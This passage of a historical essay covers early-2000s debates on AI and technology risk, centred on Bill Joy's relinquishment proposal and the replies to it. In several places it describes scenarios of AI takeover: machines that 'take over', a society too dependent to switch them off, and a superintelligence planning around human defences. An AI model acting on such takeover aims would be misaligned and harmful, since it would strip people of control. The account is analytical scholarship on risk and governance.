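De Garis called himself a Cosmist at heart and thought that never building artilects would be a greater tragedy than human extinction, but he wanted to warn the public so that people could stop the Cosmists if they chose. He opposed an immediate halt because he expected artificial brains to do useful work for 30 or 40 years before they became threatening. But waiting would strengthen the two obstacles he saw to a later halt. He thought the machines would soon be too useful to suppress, and that economic and military pressure would probably make artilects inevitable.

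De Garis's own machines were far from dangerous. In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) described a plan to control a robot kitten with a brain of 75 million artificial neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain. They used a computer version of natural selection to design the circuits.

Colleagues treated Hugo de Garis as an eccentric. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, Ben Goertzel recalls a computer scientist asking whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". In June 2000, after members of the Extropians list had complained about sensational coverage of de Garis, Brian Atkins wrote there that he doubted anyone could debate AI when nobody could know the outcome. He suggested asking how far people could manage the risk, and how it compared with the risk of not developing AI.

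### What Hawking told Focus

Hawking's warning appeared in the German magazine *Focus* in early September 2001, and much of the English-speaking press misreported it. In *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, Paton Walsh (2001) wrote in the *Observer* that Hawking recommended genetic modification to keep ahead of computers, which he supposedly said doubled their performance every month.

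Amara Angelica of the website KurzweilAI.net asked Hawking for his original English. Angelica (2001) reported in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* that *Focus* had asked him whether intelligent robots or genetically engineered people were more likely to succeed humanity. He answered that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because each change took about 18 years to show its effect, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over", though he gave no date, and said that people urgently needed direct connections between brains and computers.

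By Hawking's figures, computing power would double twelve times, or grow about 4,000-fold, in the 18 years needed for one genetic change. Genetic engineering therefore could not keep up, and Hawking treated connecting brains to computers as the urgent measure.

Angelica blamed translation into German and back. That may not explain everything, because a 2001 news report, *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I*, quotes Hawking as urging the genetic route "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones", and the English statement contains nothing like this. But the Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reports that Hawking later gave the *Financial Times* almost the same account of genetic engineering and computer speeds. This supports the version he sent to Angelica.

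### Whether joining the machines would help

Kurzweil answered Hawking within days. He accepted that machine intelligence was accelerating but denied that strong AI (AI at or above the human level) should be avoided. He also thought that a brain joined to a computer would eventually be more than 99.999 per cent non-biological.

De Garis had used almost the same figure to make an objection. He imagined a mother who adds a speck of advanced computing material to her baby's brain. Nearly all the child's thinking would then be machine thinking, so he concluded that she had in effect killed her baby and replaced it with an artilect in human form. Terrans would fear such cyborgs as much as artilects, and perhaps more, because the cyborgs would be hard to tell from people. He also called it naive to expect cyborgs to prevent the conflict, since that would require all of humanity to change at the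 same rate.

Warwick partly conceded the point about identity. After nine days with his first implant, he told Salon that a person linked to a computer becomes something different and that "your values and judgment will change". If so, connecting people to machines would not by itself protect what they now care about. Someone would still have to make sure the machine part shared human values, which is the problem Bostrom had raised with Yudkowsky in 1998.

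Of the three, only Hawking, in his 2001 statement, clearly favored changing humans instead of stopping machines. Warwick had also called for a treaty, and de Garis rejected turning humans into cyborgs as a remedy and wanted people to be able to choose a ban. Hawking's emphasis later changed. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reports that he stressed the importance of regulating AI in his last book, published after his death.

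## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research

Warwick and Hawking hoped that people could keep up with intelligent machines by connecting themselves to them, but the American computer scientist Bill Joy thought humanity might well be lost that way. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) proposed that people give up developing whatever was too dangerous in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He abbreviated the three fields to *GNR* and treated intelligent machines as part of robotics.

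### Joy's standing

Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and was its chief scientist. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had led the design of a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and at Sun he helped develop microprocessors and the programming language Java. He had also co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. According to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, *Fortune* magazine called him "The Edison of the Internet".

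Markoff (2000) pointed out in a news report on Joy's essay that warnings about uncontrolled progress usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy, however, was a leading figure in the industry he was criticising, and the same month he had a generally optimistic cover story about computers in *Fortune*. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, also attributed the attention the essay received to Joy's credibility, since the warnings were not entirely new.

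Joy's credibility came from designing computer systems. He admitted that he approached the subject as a generalist, and his forecasts about robots and nanotechnology relied heavily on Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler and physicists he knew.

### The meeting with Kurzweil and the Unabomber's text

In the autumn of 1998 Joy and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference called Telecosm. Joy was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle said this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and was shaken to hear him call it a near-term possibility. Even if Searle was right, a machine might displace people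 without being conscious, as Warwick had argued.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most describes two possible outcomes once machines can do everything better than people. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the large machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. The elite might exterminate everyone else or keep them contented, like domestic animals.

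Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people over 17 years and seriously injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Kurzweil's readers learned who the author was only when they turned the page. Joy showed the passage to friends and watched their reactions, and in his essay he too printed it before naming its author. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

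Kaczynski's crimes do not make the reasoning wrong, and the passage does not recommend violence. But quoting it drew attention away from Joy's own argument. The Register (2000) reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on the quotation. In the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), Joy said he wished web readers could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting Kaczynski.

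Joy's view of nanotechnology changed in the summer of 1999. He had admired Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but conversations with physicists had convinced him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit parts, had become practical. Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. He now expected another thirty years of progress and, by 2030, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is about the gain that doubling every eighteen months would produce.

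Joy first presented these worries on 2 October 1999, in a short talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The published text, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), warned that small groups would be able to use the new technologies and that people might create artificial intelligences beyond their own "within the next century". He asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. By the following spring, he thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and was calling for relinquishment.

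### The general argument

Joy argued from features that he thought all three technologies shared:

1. **GNR technologies can copy themselves.** A bomb explodes once, but a germ, molecular machine or robot that makes copies of itself can multiply beyond anyone's control. If every copy makes one more in each round, a single machine becomes more than a million after twenty rounds.
2. **They require knowledge, not rare materials or large plants.** Nuclear weapons needed materials that were almost impossible to obtain and closely guarded information. Chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies.
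3. **Small groups, or even individuals, could therefore cause mass destruction.** They might do it deliberately or by accident. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
4. **Commercial competition drives the technologies forward.** Government laboratories had developed most weapons of mass destruction, but companies were developing GNR technologies because they expected enormous profits.
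5. **Defences may be as dangerous as the threat.** Drexler had proposed a shield of molecular machines that would protect the living world from dangerous replicators, much as an immune system protects a body. Joy feared that the shield would attack the living world itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body.

Joy also considered whether people could escape into space, but he asked who would be responsible for those left behind and thought the dangers might follow the colonists. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic alternative.

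This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as strong as Joy's case against the other options. He gave a specific reason to distrust Drexler's shield, but only asserted that similar difficulties applied to genetics and robotics. He later told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that defenders would have to stop every virus, including unknown ones. That is a good reason to expect some attacks to succeed, but it does not show that vaccines or other defences would be as dangerous as the viruses.

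He also hardly considered ordinary regulation. In a note to the essay, he cited a paper by David Forrest on legal liability for nanotechnology. He said the paper left only government regulation to protect people, which he called "not a comforting thought". He did not explain why safety rules or licences would fail where a much more demanding system of relinquishment could succeed.

Joy gave no probability of his own for disaster. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Neither figure isolates the risk from AI. Joy's case for acting early relied more on the damage being permanent than on its likelihood. He said in Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) that a nuclear war would not end all life on Earth, but that people probably could not take back something deadly once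 they had released it into the environment.

### Engineered diseases and molecular machines

The argument fits engineered disease best. Joy's main fear about genetic engineering was what he called a White Plague, after a Frank Herbert novel in which an insane molecular biologist releases a disease that kills selectively. A government, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might do something similar. Joy did not condemn the whole field, and thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

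Joy feared that nanotechnology could produce both grey goo, which might escape in a simple laboratory accident, and weapons deliberately designed to destroy life only in one region or kill only people with certain genes. He thought the breakthrough needed to build molecular machines would quite likely come within twenty years. The general argument also applies to these machines, but only if someone can build them.

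### How far the argument covers AI

Joy feared more from intelligent machines than the dependence that Kaczynski described. He quoted Moravec's prediction that robot industries in a completely free market would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec compared this to North American animals displacing most of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents, but he thought governments could delay the outcome, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' production to support people. Joy also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and he thought it was only a small step from one intelligent robot to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

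Joy added an argument from his own work on software. After a career trying to make computer systems reliable, he believed that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things, and he expected a future of intelligent machines to go worse than its enthusiasts imagined. This is a good reason for caution about AI, and it applies even if the machines never copy themselves. But Joy also wrote that the ability of existing machines to think was "clearly absent". Like Moravec, he derived his date for intelligent robots from computing power, and he did not explain where the necessary software would come from.

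Some steps of Joy's general argument apply to AI. Companies had strong reasons to compete over it, and if personal computers became as powerful as he expected, an intelligent program might not need rare materials or large facilities. But small groups and self-copying are less important to the AI dangers he described. In Moravec's scenario, the robots belong to whole industries, and in Kaczynski's, society becomes dependent on machines through a long series of convenient decisions. Both could happen without a terrorist or a laboratory accident, and keeping dangerous information from individuals would not prevent them.

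Joy's argument also omits a danger that Bostrom had raised on the Extropians list in 1998, that of a single superintelligence whose goals leave no room for people. Joy mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and Moravec's idea that laws should require robot industries to be "nice", but he did not discuss how to give a machine good goals.

Joy's interviews show the same uncertainty about whom to restrain. He told Salon that he was worried about "crazy people" who could design new diseases and make them with their own computers, not about commercial companies. He told Walker that he worried more about a normal business venture ending in a disaster nobody had foreseen than about a James Bond villain. The second fear fits AI much better, and addressing it would mean restraining companies.

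Some newspapers gave AI more prominence than Joy did. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opened with a nightmare world in which "supersmart machines" force humanity into extinction. Joy worried mainly about destructive self-replication in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

### The example of the atomic scientists

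Joy took his main historical warning from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues began the work because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. After Germany surrendered, some of them suggested stopping. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and Joy thought the project most likely went on because of momentum, since the first test was close.

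The physicists had also worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. After the war, a plan for international control of nuclear weapons work failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. Joy concluded that scientists had to take responsibility before a project gained momentum. He thought the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, had started about fifteen years too late.

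Joy recognised that the comparison with nuclear weapons was imperfect. In 2000 the United States was not at war with an enemy that might develop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) first, so researchers had less excuse to hurry. But nuclear work had been easier to monitor, because governments could detect tests and radioactivity and could separate most military uses from commercial ones. The military and commercial uses of GNR technologies could not be separated as clearly.

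Deciding when to stop is also difficult. The atomic scientists knew what they were building and could see that the test was near. Joy warned that the last step to a self-copying machine might be small and sudden, so waiting for clear evidence could mean waiting too long. This is a reason to stop early, but it does not establish when useful research becomes too dangerous.

### Relinquishment, verification and an ethical code

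Relinquishment, as Joy proposed it, applied to "certain GNR technologies" and the knowledge behind them, not to all work in the three fields.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Creating the weapons would take enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. International conventions took the same approach to biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

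The biological weapons precedent supports giving up a weapon that would make its owner less safe, but it gives less support for giving up research that could also cure diseases or earn large profits. In April 2000, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* also objected that Iraq and the former Soviet Union had ignored the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty also permitted defensive research, which is almost identical to weapons research.

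Joy knew that enforcement would be hard. He called for a system of verification like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", with checks on computer networks as well as at physical sites. Inspectors would need to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and the harder that was, the more companies would have to reveal. He therefore suggested new protections for intellectual property, and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. In his interview with Salon he raised the idea of unpublished patents, then doubted that anyone could enforce a patent whose contents were secret.

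Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, similar to doctors' Hippocratic oath. They would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction or their knowledge-based equivalents, and would report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He presented this as an answer to a call by Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on such weapons. Such a code might expose hidden work inside a company, but it would do little against a lone attacker who had no intention of following it.

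Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous. He told Salon that the work did not, because attackers need overwhelming force while defenders need systems that work. He had little control over the growing speed of personal computers, on which his forecast depended.

### What Joy left open

Joy did not specify in the essay which AI research should stop. He did not say whether relinquishment would cover programs that learn, programs that improve themselves, or only robots that can copy themselves. He also did not say whether researchers should give up molecular electronics, although he expected it to supply the computing power for intelligent machines. An inspector would need answers to these questions to tell forbidden work from permitted work.

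Joy did not say who should decide what to give up either. He wrote that people could understand what to relinquish if they agreed "as a species" on what they wanted, and he proposed discussions through the American Academy and the Pugwash conferences. He admitted to Walker that the institutions needed to decide such questions did not exist. In 2003 he told Reiss that he did not want the government to do it and that scientific communities should police themselves, with international organisations taking a lead in promoting ethical conduct. Self-policing is hard to reconcile with his earlier call for inspections modelled on arms control, which would need some authority able to enter laboratories and company networks.

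Joy's later suggestions moved further from an outright halt. Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research* reports that he wanted businesses doing high-risk research to buy insurance against catastrophes, and science guilds to have the power to limit access to dangerous ideas. Insurance would make risky projects more expensive without banning a whole line of research.

The essay also gives no date or condition for resuming work. The word "moratorium" came from readers and does not appear in the essay. The Los Angeles Times came close to that reading, taking Joy to mean that people should pause long enough to think carefully. Salon described a call for "limiting or regulating research", while *Joy to the World* reduced his message to "Technological research must be stopped". Joy proposed something narrower than a halt to all research but potentially more lasting than a pause,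 since he thought some knowledge was "best forgone".

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Joy told Reiss that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed a set of solutions, and that he had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon afterwards. He did not expect quick results, and in April 2000 he told Salon that the world was "a very long way from any prospect of any action". He later wrote two book manuscripts, the first a warning and the second a set of prescriptions, but by the end of 2003 he was holding back because the prescriptions did not satisfy him.

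## How Joy's proposal was received

Joy's essay drew published replies within days, and people were still answering it a year later. Many respondents accepted some of the dangers, but hardly any wanted to give up the research. Some argued that nobody could enforce relinquishment, or that it would be wrong to try. Others thought Joy had overlooked the ways societies already control technology, or doubted that machines as intelligent as people were coming at all.

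### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 Joy defended his proposal at Stanford University, on a panel with Kurzweil and Moravec, whose books had alarmed him. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised the one-day symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an eyewitness report, put the overflow crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel. He did not want another argument about whether machines could be conscious, so nobody spoke for Searle's view.

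Craig Kaplan's notes on the day appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). According to Kaplan, Hofstadter described a "high IQ" route to destruction, in which intelligent machines take over, and a "low IQ" route, in which mindless nanotechnology turns everything into grey goo. Joy repeated the case for relinquishment he had made in *Wired*.

In organism.earth's transcript of his talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec agreed with Joy that people could develop these technologies on a small scale without special materials. He argued that this made the possibility of stopping them "essentially zero". He also said competition would keep the work going, because a company that made one process slightly better would grow at another's expense.

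Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, gave three more reasons against relinquishment: people who do no research do not understand what they are discussing, "bad guys" will get the technology anyway, and technology can save lives. He also suggested asking whether a technology mainly helps attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. Joy, sitting next to him, asked which kind nanotechnology was. The eyewitness thought Merkle dodged the question. The answer matters because if nanotechnology favours attackers, developing it quickly in many countries could leave everyone less safe.

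John Holland, a computer scientist known for programs that imitate evolution, took a middle position. He said that the Manhattan Project had posed the same types of danger and that people had dealt with them by setting up bodies to regulate the work and discuss the risks. He thought it was most important to avoid mistakes that nobody could recover from.

Late in the afternoon Kurzweil presented a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all work on software and hardware. The audience laughed. Within half an hour Kurzweil conceded that full speed ahead with everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The eyewitness, who sympathised with Joy, thought most of the audience preferred Merkle's promise of a machine in every home that could make whatever people wanted. A crowd gathered around Joy in the hallway afterwards, but neither account mentions any other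 speaker endorsing relinquishment.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Kurzweil (2000) published a fuller reply, *Promise and Peril*, that October. He wrote that he often defended Joy against people who considered such technologies impossible. He thought laboratories would soon be able to engineer terrible diseases, and he expected self-copying nanomachines, though probably not for more than two decades. But he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. Kurzweil read the *Wired* essay as a call to abandon whole fields such as nanotechnology, whereas he favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would avoid particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field continued.

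Kurzweil pointed out that a government could not stop nanotechnology by closing a single project, because it was the result of a long trend towards smaller components throughout industry and many groups were pursuing it for different purposes. He quoted a passage arguing that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich society. Then he revealed that Kaczynski had written it. Kurzweil expected that if governments banned a whole field, the work would continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

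Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, had gone further in May. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered cures, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because only responsible people would give up the technologies. He therefore wanted open societies to develop them faster so that they would have defences ready.

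Joy's best available answer was that inventing something dangerous is much harder than copying it, a point he had already made about biological weapons. A terrorist who could follow a published method might be unable to discover it, so a halt by the leading laboratories could delay its discovery for a long time. The passage Kurzweil borrowed from Kaczynski supports this answer, because if advanced technology needs a whole industrial society behind it, a secret group cut off from that society will struggle to develop it.

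This answer works better against terrorists than against governments, which can fund and hide laboratories. Joy had also made it harder to use by emphasising how little the new technologies would require. If a small group could invent them unaided, Moravec was probably right that nobody could stop their development. If only large, well-funded laboratories could invent them, a halt was more practical, but individuals would become a threat only after those laboratories had done the work.

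Kurzweil's narrower rules were easier to state. One, proposed by the Foresight Institute, was never to build a machine that can copy itself in the natural environment. Another was never to build one that carries its own copying instructions. In Merkle's *broadcast architecture*, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, so its owners could stop it from copying itself by cutting off the signal. Drexler had a similar idea, which More mentioned, in which a machine stops working without an ingredient that is rare in nature. These designs could prevent accidents, but More admitted that less cautious or less benevolent developers would not adopt them.

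None of these rules dealt with AI. Kurzweil asked who could say whether robots more intelligent than people would stay "reliably friendly", but he did not say which AI designs researchers should avoid. He also wanted regulators to oversee the new technologies and the police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and he acknowledged that this would take away some privacy too.

### The comparison with computer viruses

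As evidence that defences could work, Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, self-copying programs that had not existed a few decades earlier. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but programmers had developed what he called an immune system. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers and communication links.

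He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that this strengthened his case. Because the harm is small, more people are willing to release viruses and the response is fairly relaxed. People would respond far more intensely to something that could kill on a large scale. Moravec had made a similar argument at Stanford. He expected that an engineered disease would do considerable damage at first, but that a thousand times as many people would then work to defeat it as had worked to create it.

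The comparison shows that defenders can outnumber attackers and share what they learn. But protection against a new computer virus often comes only after it has infected some machines and analysts have studied it. Owners can usually erase infected machines and start again, but deaths cannot be reversed, so a defence that depends on learning from its first failures is acceptable only if those failures stay small.

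How small they stay depends on how fast the threat spreads and how long the defenders take to find and distribute a remedy. Suppose the remedy takes 30 days. In that time, something that doubles every three days will multiply about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). Something that doubles every day will multiply about a billionfold (2^30), unless it runs out of victims or raw material first. An intense effort might shorten the 30 days, but some delay would remain.

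Another weakness of Kurzweil's percentage is that it compares many small losses with a large benefit, whereas Joy feared a single loss from which humanity could not recover. A good record against small losses gives little information about the chance of the large one.

The analogy is weakest for intelligent machines. A computer virus cannot study the programmers who write antivirus software, but a superintelligence could anticipate people's defences and plan around them. People therefore could not assume that their greater numbers would give them the advantage.

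### The cost of giving up the research

More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". The new technologies might relieve the hunger, disease and disability that billions of people suffered, and he believed lives would be lost in every year without them. He included deaths from old age, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". He argued that people mourn a sudden disaster but accept the same loss when it happens one person at a time. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments had been cancelled because someone might misuse the methods.

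More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. More agreed that relinquishment would be the moral choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction. But he thought Joy had reached his conclusion by ignoring the sacrifice and exaggerating the chance of success.

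Joy could have accepted this way of weighing the question. With six billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves

0.01 × 6,000,000,000 = 60 million

lives on average, without counting anyone born later. A small reduction in risk could therefore justify a large cost. More's reply would be that relinquishment achieves no reduction at all, since he put its chance of success at practically zero and thought a partial version would increase the danger. His moral case against Joy therefore relied heavily on his claim that nobody could enforce the policy.

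Joy could also have objected that More was attacking a broader ban than the one Joy had proposed. More wrote that Joy would stop progress in robotics and AI, and that this would be a misfortune for people regaining their hearing and sight through implants. Joy had called for giving up only certain technologies, and nothing in his essay singled out such implants. But because he never listed the technologies he meant, his critics could choose their own examples. The argument from lost lives is stronger against giving up a technology permanently than against a moratorium, because a pause with an end date delays cures without abandoning them.

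More had another argument that did not depend on enforcement. He wrote that relinquishment might still be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances, because survival alone was not enough. He valued knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits, and quoted the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who asked how man should be overcome rather than preserved. More did not consider it a loss if people gradually took machine intelligence into their bodies and became something greater. He borrowed the software industry slogan "embrace and extend", and thought the danger would be lower if people absorbed the technology quickly and continuously.

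Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had written his master's thesis on self-copying machines, made the same kind of argument in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), a line-by-line reply to the essay. He wrote that if people understood intelligence well enough to give it to machines, they would understand it well enough to increase their own. That may be true in the long run, but the two would not necessarily happen at the same speed. Engineers can redesign a machine and run it again immediately, while changes to a brain have to work in a living person.

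More's preference for risk over mere survival also raises a question of consent. A person may choose to risk his own life for knowledge or self-improvement, but developing a technology that endangers everyone imposes that risk on people who do not share his values. More said little about these people, some of whom would be content to remain human.

Although More was hostile to Joy, he took runaway AI seriously. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. This almost reversed the priorities of Joy, whose most detailed case was about engineered disease. More called for further thought about ways to limit an independent superintelligence, but he had no specific remedy for this danger, which he considered among the most serious.

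### Public resistance and institutions

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid thought Joy and the optimists made the same mistake. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) called it tunnel vision, meaning that people extend the path of one technology into the future and ignore everything around it. Their main example was the physicist R. M. Langer's 1940 prediction that uranium would heat homes and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because of cost, politics, public protest and unexpected technical problems.

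Brown and Duguid applied this reasoning to each of Joy's three technologies. Genetic engineering had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, especially in farming. Then European groups used law and regulation against it, Indian protesters attacked companies selling engineered seeds, and Monsanto had to suspend its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a type of engineered corn, but removing it from the food supply was costing the company hundreds of millions. Brown and Duguid concluded that companies had to persuade the public as well as solve technical problems.

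This example weakens the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. Protesters, regulators and customers had halted some work and made other work unattractive without a worldwide agreement. Joy could have used it to support a limited form of relinquishment. But terrorists and secret weapons laboratories, unlike food companies, do not need willing customers. People also responded to StarLink corn after it had spread, which would be too late for the kind of disease Joy feared.

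Nanotechnology was barely past the design stage. Merkle and Drexler had simulated molecular machines at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Brown and Duguid accepted that the simulations showed such machines were possible in theory. But nobody had found a practical way to get from the simulations to a useful system, so Brown and Duguid thought it was too early to fear that one would get out of control. They still wanted planners to consult the public early, and they believed the nanotechnologists were already doing so.

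Brown and Duguid were more dismissive of robots. They saw software agents that searched the internet as complements to people, not rivals, because the agents were useful for things people do badly, such as sorting large amounts of data, but poor at judgement and taste. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense, language and social skills of a five-year-old. In their view, robots could not learn in any significant way and lacked the social life through which humans learn to think.

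They also cited Humanoids 2000, a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans on a scale from zero to five. The collective answer was zero. This shows that people working on humanlike robots did not share Joy's fear, but zero was only the lowest rating available, and it came without any argument that displacement was impossible.

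Brown and Duguid's more general argument was that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did when they fought disease with sanitation. They pointed to the economist Thomas Malthus, who reasoned in 1798 that population doubles at regular intervals while food supply grows by equal steps. Over two centuries this would have multiplied the population by 256 and food production by only nine, but the population grew about sixfold and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid thought the first self-copying machines would probably be fragile and need carefully controlled conditions, which would give people a chance to contain them.

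That is a good answer to grey goo, at least in its early stages. It is a weaker answer to the fear of an intelligent machine that people have connected to everything they depend on. Such a machine would already have the surroundings it needed, and it could kill people or take control without copying itself.

Brown and Duguid called for new institutions, comparable to the laws and associations that Americans created in the early twentieth century and to the agencies that later supervised nuclear power. They did not design any, so they left roughly the same gap as Joy. They hoped that his warning would prove "self-unfulfilling", because people who took it seriously would prevent the disaster. In that case, the absence of a disaster would not show that he had been wrong to warn about it.

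### Whether intelligent machines were coming

Several computer scientists rejected the forecasts Joy had relied on. On 19 October 2000, Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on how computers would affect the world of 2050. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), most of the panel expected machines to match or surpass human reasoning within fifty years. In a recorded interview, Joy asked again whether people wanted to make a robotic intelligence that exceeded their own.

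Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. He did not think society would spend billions of dollars to create robots that exceeded human abilities. Joy could answer that nobody would need to approve such a project all at once. At Stanford, Moravec had described a progression from a robot vacuum cleaner to a household robot with arms, then to a general-purpose robot, and then to robots that learn and reason. Customers would pay for each step because it was useful, and the total investment could become enormous even if nobody had set out to build robots that surpassed humans.

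David Gelernter, Joy's friend and one of Kaczynski's victims, argued that a computer would not think until it could reproduce the full range of the human mind, including emotion and dreams. Warwick had already replied to this argument that a machine need not think like a human to be dangerous. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that people should concentrate on making the future instead of predicting it, and that the villain was more often a human than a computer. Simon had reason to distrust predictions, since he had wrongly forecast in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a human could do.

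Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave the most detailed technical argument. In *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000), he accepted that computers might become a million times faster in about thirty years, but argued that software was not improving at anything like that rate. Ten years earlier, a program had indexed the files on his laptop in an hour. His new laptop was far faster in every way, yet the same job took all night.

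He gave several reasons for this:

- **Larger problems often need disproportionately more work.** If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, for instance, a computer 100 times as fast can handle a problem only ten times as large in the same time.
- **The parts of a computer improve at different speeds.** The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them, which slowed down his indexing program.
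- **Software is brittle.** A small error can stop a whole program, and large programs accumulate old code that nobody can easily replace.

Kurzweil and others hoped that software might evolve by itself. Lanier answered that over a decade of research on evolving programs had produced impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general. He also argued that the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change much. For example, germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

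John Koza, who invented a method of evolving programs, had offered more encouraging evidence at Stanford. He estimated that a brain has about 10^12 connections, each of which takes about a thousandth of a second to process information, and so performs 10^15 operations per second. He called that amount of computing a "brain-second". His experiments had begun to produce results comparable to human performance when they used one to three brain-seconds. This suggests that faster machines could make a known method much more capable, although his results were for particular problems and did not show general intelligence.

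Lanier's case was strongest against dates such as Joy's, which relied on computing power alone. He saw no evidence that hardware would outpace the problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", but neither he nor anyone else could rule out such achievements. He acknowledged this when he said that, if the forecasts had any credibility, the most important question for humanity's future was whether software was inherently unwieldy or merely badly made.

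Lanier used the same argument against Joy's fear of engineered disease. Biotechnology companies were building incompatible databases and modelling programs, so exhausted researchers would have to keep moving data between them. He concluded that bad software would keep ambitious biological engineering expensive. That might put biological weapons beyond a lone attacker's reach for a while, but a government could afford to pay the researchers.

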